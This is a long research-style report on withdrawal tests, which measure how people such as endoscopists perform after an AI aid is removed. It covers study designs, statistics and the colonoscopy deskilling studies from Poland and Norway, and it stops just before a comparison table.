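# Testing what people can still do after an AI aid is withdrawn

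## What does taking the aid away test?

A withdrawal test measures how well people do a task after they lose a tool they have been using for it. For example, a hospital might switch off the AI software that a doctor has used for a year to help read scans. The doctor reads the usual kind of scans without it for a day, and the result is what the doctor catches and misses.

How people feel when an AI aid is withdrawn is weak evidence of what they can still do. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). But people can feel uneasy without the software and still do the work well, and they can lose a skill without noticing. Researchers have therefore measured the work itself, among doctors, pilots, navigators, accountants and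 chatbot users.

In this report, an aid is any tool that does part of a task or advises on it, from an autopilot to a chatbot. Counsel is advice to someone who keeps the formal power to decide. The principal is the person or body that an AI serves and whose instructions it follows, such as a doctor, a company or a ministry.

Aided performance is how well the person and the aid do the task together, and unaided performance is how well the person does it without the aid. The baseline is a measurement of unaided performance taken before the aid was introduced. Retained capacity is how well the person can still do the task unaided after a period of using the aid.

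Suppose a doctor found 80 of every 100 tumours before using AI software, finds 92 with it, and finds 74 on a day when it is off. The 18-point drop from 92 to 74 shows how much the doctor's results now depend on the software. Only the 6-point drop from the baseline of 80 suggests that the doctor has changed. Without that baseline, a hospital could not tell how much of the 18-point drop was due to lost skill and how much to the absence of a useful tool.

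An aid can also be absent in different ways. Under alternating use, a person works with the aid on some cases and without it on others, as when a clinic has the software in only one of its rooms. Under full removal, the person works without it on all cases for a sustained period.

### Why aided performance cannot show what the person can do

When people follow an aid's advice most of the time, their results are mostly the aid's results. A simple model makes the point. Let *a* be the share of cases the aid gets right, *u* the share the person would get right alone, and *r* the share of cases in which the person goes along with the aid. If those cases are no easier or harder than the rest, then

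aided performance = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *u*.

Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time and the doctor follows it in 95% of cases. A doctor who would be right 80% of the time alone then scores 89.5% with the aid. If that doctor's own accuracy falls to 60%, the aided score falls to 88.5%. The 20-point loss of skill lowers the aided score by only one point, which a hospital could easily put down to chance. Real doctors choose when to overrule the aid, so the true relation is more complicated, but the more they defer to it, the less their aided score reflects their own skill.

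Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, calls a task "copyable" if a person can answer it correctly by repeating a correct verdict from the assistant. Someone who copies and someone who examines the evidence give the same answer, but they may perform very differently on a new case months later without the assistant. Trattner also sets a demanding standard for what people should retain. They must be able to carry out a check and notice, unprompted, that a case calls for it. A test that tells people which rule to apply could therefore overstate what they have retained.

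Experiments with professionals have found that results with an aid can differ from results after it is withdrawn. In one that Trattner describes, management consultants did data-science tasks better while they had GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI. When they answered a set of questions without it afterward, they knew about as much as a comparison group who had used only the usual online resources.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) summarises a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved the drafting of junior lawyers more than that of senior ones. On a later task without AI, the seniors held most of the remaining advantage and the juniors showed no average gain. Ranking the lawyers by how much AI helped them would therefore have roughly reversed their ranking by how much they retained.

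When the principal is an organisation, its members' skills are only part of what there is to measure. Riva and colleagues distinguish what individuals can do from what the organisation can do, which also depends on shared knowledge, routines, and whether a solution survives after the people who found it leave. They treat what people and AI can do together as a third capability, which can improve while the people become less able to supervise or replace the AI.

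### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

Psychologists met the same problem in classrooms and laboratories long before AI. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support long-term retention and use in new settings. They define performance as what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it, which fluctuates for temporary reasons. They review evidence that learning and performance can each change without the other.

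In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Some rats always found food at the end, some never did, and a third group found none until day 11. Until then, the third group made about as many errors as the rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, its errors quickly dropped to about the level of the rats that had always been fed. The third group had been learning the maze for days without showing it in their behaviour.

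People can also do better during practice but worse later, so a teacher who judges by practice alone can choose the worse method. Rohrer and Taylor taught people to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group finished all the problems on one shape before moving to the next, while another worked on the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the second group did better a week later.

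Asking people how much they have learned does not solve this problem, because they tend to judge by how practice went. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students rated cramming as more effective than spreading study out, despite a century of evidence to the contrary. A doctor's estimate of how well they would manage without the software may be no more reliable.

The distinction also affects when to test. Scores from the first minutes after an aid is withdrawn still measure performance in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense. Riva and colleagues note that a drop at that point may reflect lost motivation or the sudden change in conditions, as well as missing skill. Testing again after people have had time to adjust helps separate these causes.

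### What happens when guidance stops

Research on physical skills comes closer to testing an aid, because the experimenters gave learners help and then took it away. In a 1968 study by Baker, which Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people learned to follow a moving target with a joystick. Another person physically guided some of them through the movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched.

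In a later study of cricketers, a harness that restricted the bowler's movement improved bowling technique in the short term but brought no lasting benefit over practising without it.

Much of the theory behind such results goes back to a 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter, which dealt with feedback on errors rather than physical guidance. The review gave rise to the guidance hypothesis. As Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite describe it in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, feedback helps people learn when they use it to reduce their errors, but harms learning when they come to rely on it. A learner who hears the score after every attempt has little need to learn to judge whether the attempt was good, and so lacks that ability when the scores stop.

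Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army, recall that the 1984 review found only a few experiments that had tested people later without feedback. In two of these, learners who got feedback on a tenth of their attempts did worse in practice than learners who got it every time, but better on a test on a later day. However, both groups had received feedback ten times in total, so the group with less frequent feedback had also practised ten times as much.

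Schmidt and Shapiro removed that flaw in an experiment with 48 students, who had to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. Two of the groups made 102 attempts each. One group was told its times after every attempt, the other after every third. Two days later, when no one received feedback, the group that had been given less feedback was slightly more accurate, but not significantly so in statistical terms. Schmidt and Shapiro still concluded from all their experiments together that frequent feedback can lead to overreliance.

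Later work has weakened the claim about feedback. In *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022) pooled the studies and found that giving less feedback had no significant effect on performance, either during practice or on later tests. They also judged the studies far too small to detect effects reliably, which leaves the question open.

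Some results conflict with the guidance hypothesis. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning an unfamiliar arm movement retained it better if they had received audio feedback on every attempt rather than on half of them. The paper suggests that this is because the movement was complex. Studies that support the guidance hypothesis have mostly used simple laboratory tasks, such as moving a lever in a set pattern, while more frequent feedback has helped with harder tasks, such as using a ski simulator.

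How far these findings apply to an AI adviser depends partly on when it gives advice. An AI that marks a lesion before the doctor has looked resembles Baker's guiding hand. One that comments after the doctor has decided is closer to feedback, where the evidence of harm is weakest. Most of these experiments also studied beginners learning a simple movement, whereas reading a scan is a complex task that professionals have usually mastered before they start using the software. Motor learning research therefore gives a good reason to measure unaided performance separately, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether a radiologist's scores will rise or fall.

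### Deskilling, never-skilling and upskilling

A low score with the aid off can have different causes. One is deskilling, the loss of a skill that a person once had. For example, an experienced endoscopist who could find growths in the bowel unaided might find fewer after a period of relying on software. One observational study reports a decline of that kind.

Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because the aid did the work during training. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, treat both as risks for doctors. The medical newsletter samirgrovermd illustrates never-skilling with a trainee who does nearly all their early colonoscopies with computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks suspected lesions on the video. The trainee may never learn to search the bowel wall without it.

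An expert and a trainee might miss the same growths when the software fails, but their results need different baselines. The expert's performance can be compared with their own earlier unaided record. The trainee has no such record, or only a beginner's, so the useful comparison is with people who trained without the software. Such comparisons are scarce in medicine. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking and calls never-skilling a risk model, not a proven phenomenon.

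"Deskilling" is also used in a looser sense, which can cause confusion. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* adopts a definition under which clinicians are deskilled when they get fewer opportunities to exercise a skill. Fewer opportunities may well lead to a loss of skill, but a doctor can practise less and remain just as good. Only measuring unaided performance can show whether the loss has happened.

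Upskilling is a gain in unaided performance that results from using the aid. Riva and colleagues cite a company that gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents in stages. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. When the assistant went down, the agents kept part of that improvement, which suggests that they had learned something from its advice. The company could not have known from the 15% alone whether the agents would keep any of the gain without the assistant.

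An aid can also teach people the wrong thing. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes "mis-skilling", in which clinicians absorb errors or biases from an AI's output into their own practice. Taking the aid away does not remove these errors, and a test that records only the number of right answers may not distinguish them from ordinary forgetting.

Not every missing skill is a problem, either. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System whom Tanner also quotes, once worried that younger colleagues who trained on keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade said, they no longer need to, because the technology can now deal with many of those complications. A withdrawal test would have correctly found the gap in their training, but whether the gap matters depends on how often the aid will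 be missing or wrong and what happens to the patient when it is.

### Why the question arises for AI advisers

Judgement is harder to give up safely than most skills, because people need it to direct the aid. One approach to making AI safe is to build systems that obey their principals and stop when told to. If a ministry orders something harmful because nobody there saw the harm, such an AI will comply. Its safety therefore depends on the judgement of the people instructing it, who may have been taking its advice for years.

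If officials' own judgement has weakened while they have been using the AI, they may approve whatever it recommends, and their approval no longer works as an independent check. Joint decisions could still look good as long as the AI's advice was good. Unless the ministry had tested its officials without the AI, it would have little warning of how they would decide if the advice were wrong or unavailable.

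## What comparison shows that the aid changed the person?

The doctor in the earlier example found 74 of every 100 tumours with the AI software off. Whether the software had changed the doctor depends on how many the doctor would have found that day without ever having used it. Nobody can observe that number, so every withdrawal test has to estimate it, for example from the doctor's own baseline or the scores of colleagues who never had the software. A hospital can conclude more from the 74 if the estimate is good.

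### One score, or a score before and after

A single unaided score can't be compared with how the person would have scored had they never used the aid. *One-Group Designs*, a textbook chapter by Price, Jhangiani and colleagues (2017), gives the example of an advertiser who reports that 80% of women noticed brighter skin after using a cleanser for a month. The figure means little because nobody knows how many would have noticed the same without the cleanser. A single score can still be useful to a hospital. If 74 is too low for a day when the software fails, the hospital has a problem, even though the score can't show whether the software caused it.

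A baseline lets the hospital see that scores have changed, but not whether the aid changed them, because the equipment, the patients and the doctors' experience also change over a year. Price and colleagues give an example from psychotherapy. In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck reviewed 24 before-and-after studies, in which about two-thirds of patients had improved. Hospital and insurance records suggested that similar patients recovered at about the same rate without therapy, so the studies gave no evidence that it worked. Later experiments with control groups showed that therapy does work.

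More measurements make a before-and-after comparison stronger. If a doctor's detection rate held steady for a year and then dropped within weeks of the software being introduced, a slow trend is unlikely to explain the drop. *False Dichotomies and Health Policy Research Designs* counts this design, called an interrupted time series, among the strong alternatives to a randomised trial. However, the design works best for abrupt changes, and a skill that fades over years may look just like a trend.

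### Removing the aid, or using it on only some cases

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, call a study that adds a third period, after the aid has gone, a removed-treatment design. If unaided scores are lower just after a period of use and then rise over the weeks without the aid, a trend in one direction cannot explain both changes.

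Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of CADe. The weakness of this design is that the periods always come in the same order. The less experienced doctors reached the last period about 17 months after the first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill from using CADe.

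A fixed order can mislead even when a study takes only an afternoon. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a study in which people judged health claims, the first four with an AI and the last four without. In one group, accuracy fell from 88.6% with the AI to 69.2% without it. Tiredness may have caused part of that drop, and practice may have made it smaller. Randomizing which claims came with help would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the order.

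When people alternate between working with and without the aid, nobody has to give it up for long. A clinic can keep collecting scores from a room without the software and compare them with its baseline, as researchers did in the Polish colonoscopy study that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews.

The clinic must also watch which patients go to which room. If staff send the difficult cases to the room with the software, doctors will seem to do better without it than they really do. Assigning patients to rooms at random prevents this.

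Testing doctors while they alternate between working with and without the software can give a different answer from testing them after it is fully removed, even when both tests are sound. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the software may affect doctors more strongly while they are still using it for other patients, and that the effect may fade once it is gone. A hospital worried about a brief outage needs the first kind of test, and one considering giving up the software needs the second.

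### Subtracting the change in people without the aid

A control group is a set of comparable people who take the same unaided tests but do not use the aid in between. The effect of the aid is then

effect = (users' unaided score after − users' baseline) − (controls' unaided score after − controls' baseline).

The aid's effect is the users' change in score minus the controls' change, a calculation economists call difference-in-differences. If users go from 70 to 63 while controls go from 70 to 72, the effect is −7 − 2 = −9. The users end up nine points below where they would probably have been without the aid.

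The tester cannot tell from the formula what the nine points consist of. If the controls gained two points by learning, the users lost seven points of skill and missed two more they could have gained. But if the second test was two points easier, the users lost all nine. To tell which happened, the tester has to know whether the two tests were equally hard.

An aid can have a negative effect even when its users improve. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with or without access to an AI, then alone again. Between the two unaided tests, scores rose by 1.95 correct items per minute for people without the AI and by 1.32 for people with cheap access to it. A before-and-after comparison of the AI users would have shown only a gain, but subtracting the other group's gain gives an effect of −0.63. The evidence for that difference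 was weak (*p* < 0.10 in a one-sided test, where the usual threshold is 0.05).

The subtraction works only if, without the aid, the users would have changed as much as the controls did. A hospital that buys AI software may also be hiring new staff or taking on sicker patients. Choosing controls with the same baseline does not guarantee that the two groups were following the same trend.

### Letting chance decide who gets the aid

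Random assignment makes it much safer to assume that the groups started out alike, because any initial differences between them are due to chance. Everyone then takes the same unaided test. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this with fraction problems in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems and the other did not, and then both attempted the same three problems without it. The group that had used AI solved 57% of these three problems, compared with 74% for the control group.

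Random assignment makes the assigned groups comparable, but that no longer holds once researchers sort people by how much they chose to use the aid. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people access to an AI that revealed parts of the answer to a logic puzzle. Without the AI, heavy users later placed an average of 4.15 of six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for people who had started at a similar level and never asked for help. But when the groups were compared as assigned, people offered the more informative AI did about as well afterwards as people who had none.

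Matching people on their starting scores may not make the groups comparable. In a second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 37 people had access to the AI but reported not using it. They solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group, although neither group had used an AI and their starting scores did not differ significantly. People who turn down help may be more determined, or differ in some other way that a short pretest does not measure. Comparing heavy users of an aid with people who chose not to use it can therefore make the aid look more harmful than it is.

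The measured effect also depends on what the controls do while the other group practises with the aid. Trattner gives an invented example in which people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no extra practice. The AI had no effect compared with the second group, but added ten percentage points compared with the third. A hospital deciding whether trainees should learn with the software needs controls who practise without it. If the alternative is no training, the third group is the right comparison.

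### Testing again after a delay

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their results cannot show whether the loss lasted even until the next day. The strongest of these designs is a randomised comparison with a delayed test. Trattner proposes waiting one to two weeks, then testing people on new cases so that they cannot succeed by remembering old answers. The protocol also calls for longer follow-ups for professionals who use an aid for years.

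The tester must decide whether people keep using the aid during the wait. If doctors go back to the software for those two weeks, the second test measures the effect of two more weeks of use. If they work without it, the test measures what remains of the aid's effect after they have had a chance to recover.

Testing people twice also creates a problem, because the first test gives them practice. Someone who judges 20 scans unaided on Monday may do better the following week as a result. Trattner addresses this by randomly choosing, within each group, who takes the immediate test. Those who skip it take the delayed test without the extra practice, so their scores show how people do without it.

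### Other reasons why a score falls

Lost skill is one possible explanation for a low score after an aid is withdrawn. Others include less effort, surprise at the removal, changes in the test cases, regression to the mean, time trends and dropout. A randomised control group that takes the same test largely accounts for changes in the cases, regression to the mean and time trends, because they affect both groups alike. It does not account for less effort, surprise or dropout, because using the aid can cause them.

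People who have got used to quick answers may put in less effort. Liu and colleagues could see this happening because they did not pay for correct answers and let people skip problems without penalty. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the control group skipped 11%. Even if the AI group could have solved all the extra problems it skipped, that would account for only nine points of the 17-point gap between the groups. However, people can also answer carelessly without skipping. A study can test for reduced effort by paying for accuracy, or making the result matter in some other way, and seeing whether the gap closes.

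The surprise of losing an AI without warning may disrupt people's performance for a few minutes. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the control group a panel of worked solutions and then removed it, so that both groups saw their screens change. A tester can also announce the removal and allow a few warm-up trials before counting scores.

Repeated unaided trials then show whether performance recovers. A score that returns to baseline within a few cases suggests surprise or rustiness, while one that stays low suggests a more lasting loss of skill. A delayed retest can confirm this. Researchers should still record the first few cases, because a doctor whose software fails during an examination has no chance to practise without it first.

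People may do worse later because the later cases are harder. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* notes that schools often use a second version of a test, which may not be as equivalent to the first as its designers intended. Researchers can check for this by giving half the people version A first and the other half version B. They can't swap patients this way in live medical work, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the objection that the Polish study's patients differed before and after the software arrived. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences such as age, but not for unrecorded ones.

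**Regression to the mean.** An unusually high score is partly luck, so the next one is likely to be lower. Price and colleagues describe a bowler who averages 150, scores 220, and will almost certainly do worse in the next game. A hospital that gives new software first to the doctors with the best results last quarter should expect their scores to fall even if the software does nothing. If it starts with the worst performers, their scores will tend to rise anyway, which can hide a real loss. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that people can easily mistake this effect for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent comparison group. Averaging several baseline measurements reduces the problem, and controls chosen by the same rule show how much of it remains.

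**Time trends** can affect scores, as staff gain experience, equipment ages and referral rules change. Researchers can check for this with a control group measured over the same months or, if there isn't one, a long series of earlier scores.

Dropout and exclusions can change the mix of people who take the final test. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers, but weak controls could not. This rule and an attention check reduced the AI group from 191 people to 185 and the control group from 163 to 120, which made the remaining controls look stronger.

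The second experiment based its exclusions on a pretest that everyone took without AI, and the two groups lost similar shares of participants. The gap was six points, compared with 17 in the first experiment. Other details also changed, but the first experiment's exclusions probably inflated its result. A tester should report how many people left each group, compare their baselines with those of the people who stayed, and calculate how much the result would change if those who left had done badly.

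### How many cases a test needs

Chance alone moves scores from one period to the next, and small tests cannot separate this from a real fall. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a standard formula for comparing two percentages. Leaving clustering aside for the moment, the number of cases needed in each period is

*m* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

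Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two percentages written as fractions. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a 5% chance of detecting a change when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the given size.

In the Polish study, the share of unaided colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Putting these figures into the formula gives

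*m* = 7.84 × (0.2033 + 0.1738) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 820.

A hospital would therefore need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the software and another 820 after it. To detect a fall half as large, from 28.4% to 25.4%, it would need about 3,400 in each period. Researchers can easily underestimate these numbers. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase at each experience level to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the formula gives about 1,370.

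Adding a control group, also measured before and after, introduces two more sources of chance variation. If the controls stay at 28.4%, detecting the same six-point effect takes about 1,700 cases per group in each period, or roughly 6,800 in all. A randomised trial can compare only the final scores, which reduces the requirement to about 820 cases per group.

These figures are based on counting every case as separate evidence, but cases handled by the same doctor tend to be similar, so 40 cases from one doctor are less informative than one case from each of 40 doctors. Rutterford and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the total by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the number of cases per doctor and *ρ* measures how similar one doctor's cases are. With 40 cases per doctor and an assumed *ρ* of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95, which raises the total from 820 cases to about 2,400.

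Testing the same doctors in both periods reduces the penalty, because steady differences between doctors cancel out. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) gives the multiplier for this design as 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* − *mη*, where *m* is the number of cases per doctor in each period and *η* measures how alike a doctor's cases are across the two periods.

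If *η* is 0.04 in the same example, the multiplier is 1.35 and the hospital needs about 1,100 cases per period. If *η* is 0.02, because individual doctors' results change more between periods, it needs almost 1,800. The formula adds a further correction when there are few doctors. One doctor's results over a few months are far too few to reveal a six-point fall.

### When a test finds no significant change

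A small test will usually find no significant change even if people have lost skill. "Not significant" means only that chance could plausibly explain the difference. A hospital that tests 50 cases before and 50 after could miss a serious decline in its doctors' skill.

The confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change among experienced doctors after the software was withdrawn, but their 95% interval included a fall from 28% to about 23%. Their result is therefore compatible with no loss or with a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

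A non-inferiority test deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the tester sets a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable. The test succeeds only if the whole confidence interval lies above that limit. Suppose a hospital decides that it can accept a loss of less than three points:

| 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant change? | Loss of three points or more ruled out? |
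|---|---|---|
| −5 to +3 | No | No |
| −2 to +2 | No | Yes |
| −2.8 to −0.2 | Yes, a fall | Yes |
| −8 to −4 | Yes, a fall | No |

Neither of the first two results is statistically significant, but only the second should reassure the hospital. In the third, the doctors got worse, but by less than the hospital had decided to accept.

Trattner recommends an equivalence test to show that a difference is small in either direction. The health-claims study compared people who had seen the evidence before the AI's verdict with people who had seen the verdict first, and found no significant difference about eight days later. An equivalence test with a margin of five points either way was also inconclusive, so the study showed neither that the groups differed nor that they were equivalent.

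If the true detection rate stayed at 28.4%, a hospital would need about 3,500 cases in each period for an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point loss, before allowing for clustering. A six-point margin would cut this to about 890, but the hospital would then be treating almost any loss smaller than the one reported in Poland as acceptable. The hospital should choose the margin before anyone has seen the results, based on what the extra missed growths would mean for patients.

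## Do endoscopists find fewer polyps once the AI is off?

Colonoscopy suits a withdrawal test well because a clinic can switch off the CADe software, which marks suspected polyps, and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. The endoscopist passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it slowly back while searching the wall for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

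Researchers in Poland found that unaided detection fell after the software was introduced. Researchers in Norway and Japan found no clear fall. A second Polish group found that trainees who had learned with the software later did better without it.

### A six-point fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced CADe in late 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou's (2025) review of the study, reports that the date of the examination then decided whether a colonoscopy was done with the software. The doctors therefore alternated between working with and without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

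Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. Before they had the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study also gives the result as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change. The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of colonoscopies with one divided by the number without. The raw figures give a ratio of 0.73. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered it to 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The adjusted fall is slightly larger, probably because the share of women dropped from 62% to 55%. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so the doctors should have found more adenomas in the second period.

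The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063, compared with 0.062), and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six before. If they were missing more growths, these were probably mainly smaller ones, although the numbers are too low to rule out a change in how many serious ones they found.

### What else changed in those months

Detection was also low when the software was on. Particle.news' *AI Use in Colonoscopies Linked to Decline in Clinician Detection Skills*, a news summary, gives an ADR of 25.3% for the aided colonoscopies, three points below the 28.4% the doctors had achieved alone a few months earlier. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, CADe raised the ADR by about a fifth, from 36.7% to 44.7%. The same relative gain would have raised the Polish doctors' ADR to about 34%.

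One possible reason is that the software did little for them. CADe does not always help in ordinary practice. At Zhou's hospital, a three-month trial found an ADR of 40.1% with it and 41.8% without. But Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that the software raised detection among doctors of every skill level, based on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals and clinics.

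Alternatively, something may have lowered detection on all days, with or without the software. Less careful searching could do this, because doctors would miss more of the polyps that the software also misses. A change in the patients or the working conditions could too. The aided results therefore don't rule out deskilling, but we would also expect them if the cause had nothing to do with the doctors' skill.

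Working conditions changed during the study. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. With 74% more procedures, doctors may have hurried or been tired. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London notes in the same piece that the endoscopy department underwent major changes in the middle of the study.

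The obvious check for hurrying is withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back, but Zhou notes that the study did not report it.

Across all 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 734 with the software on and 648 without it, the ADR was about 24%, still more than four points below the first period. Zhou says it is unclear whether every unaided patient in the second period was assigned by chance. Staff might have sent patients who were more likely to have adenomas to the aided days. But moving patients between days would not change the combined ADR, so it could not explain why that fell too.

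The combined figure can't rule out a change in which patients came to the centres. The researchers adjusted for whether patients were 60 or older, for example, but the mix of ages within each group could still have shifted. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible cause, since each period covered only three months.

Some commentators took the losses as a warning to good doctors. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, says in *Editor's Pick*, UCSF CODEX's interview series on diagnosis, that the doctors who started out best declined the most. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the software had no effect. The study also had too few colonoscopies to follow individual doctors, since the 19 endoscopists averaged about 42 unaided examinations each before the software arrived and 34 after.

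### A lost skill or a changed habit

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. The study included 734 aided colonoscopies, or about 39 per doctor, so they had not used the software much.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), describes how habits might shift. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist might watch each frame less closely and take more care to bring the whole bowel wall into view. That could work well with the software on, but without it nobody would be watching the frames as closely as before.

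An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022), which Zhou describes, gives this idea some support. Endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they watched colonoscopy videos with CADe on. In another letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov argue that doctors using the software wait for its marks and stop searching systematically themselves. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review, reports that endoscopists who look more at the edges of the screen and of the bowel tend to find more polyps.

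Troya and colleagues compared eye movements with the software on and off, but they did not test whether doctors keep the narrower gaze once the software is removed after months of use. Searching less widely may be sensible while the software is also marking polyps, and doctors may return to their earlier way of searching as soon as it stops.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and the other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They also warn that the existing randomised trials of CADe may exaggerate how much the software helps. If the doctors in those trials used it for some patients, they may have done worse than usual with the others.

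The exaggeration could be large. If alternating use had lowered unaided detection by six percentage points in the 44 trials, the unaided ADR would otherwise have been 42.7% instead of 36.7%, and the software's benefit would have been two points instead of eight. Zhou considers the idea hard to support without checking in each trial whether the doctors who worked unaided had also been using the software.

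### Full removal in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. They aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies per doctor in each of three phases: before, during and after the use of CADe. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. They used this measure instead of the ADR, and it does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue. Among the inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software on and was 36.3% after it was removed. Among the experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% with the software on and 27.2% afterwards.

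Nearly all of the inexperienced doctors' rise from 31.9% before the AI to 36.3% after its removal reflects which doctors did the final examinations, so it is not good evidence that they kept more than half of their gain. Three of the seven did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies after removal, and those three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate after removal would have been 35.8%. The study's odds ratio, which accounts for differences between doctors, was 1.03 (interval 0.79 to 1.34), or almost no change.

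That ratio does not adjust for differences between the patients seen before and after the software was used. Pedersen and colleagues included a factor in their fuller statistical model only if it was strongly enough associated with detection when tested without the other patient factors, and the before-and-after comparison was not. The inexperienced doctors' patients had a median age of 56 in the first phase and 61 in the last, and in the study's model five extra years of age raised the odds of finding a polyp by 18%. The share with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom the doctors found fewer polyps, fell from 26% to 15%. The last group of patients probably had more polyps to find, which could have hidden a modest loss of skill.

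The experienced doctors' result is more stable because they did more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase. They each did about 180 colonoscopies with the software, far more than the Polish doctors did. But the software did not raise their detection rate while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it fully, and a few found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to an aid have little reason to change how they search, so their results are weaker evidence of what happens to people who rely on one.

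The researchers also counted how many doctors got better or worse. Among the inexperienced doctors, three declined, two stayed the same and two improved. Among the experienced doctors, three declined and three improved. These labels are unreliable for doctors with few cases. One of the inexperienced doctors who "declined" did only 17 colonoscopies after removal and found a polyp of the required size in three of them. Two more patients with such a polyp would have turned the decline into an improvement.

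### How far the two studies disagree

The Polish and Norwegian results are closer than their difference in statistical significance suggests. The Polish study found a significant fall and the Norwegian study did not. The last column below converts each odds ratio's interval into percentage points, starting from the group's rate before the software.

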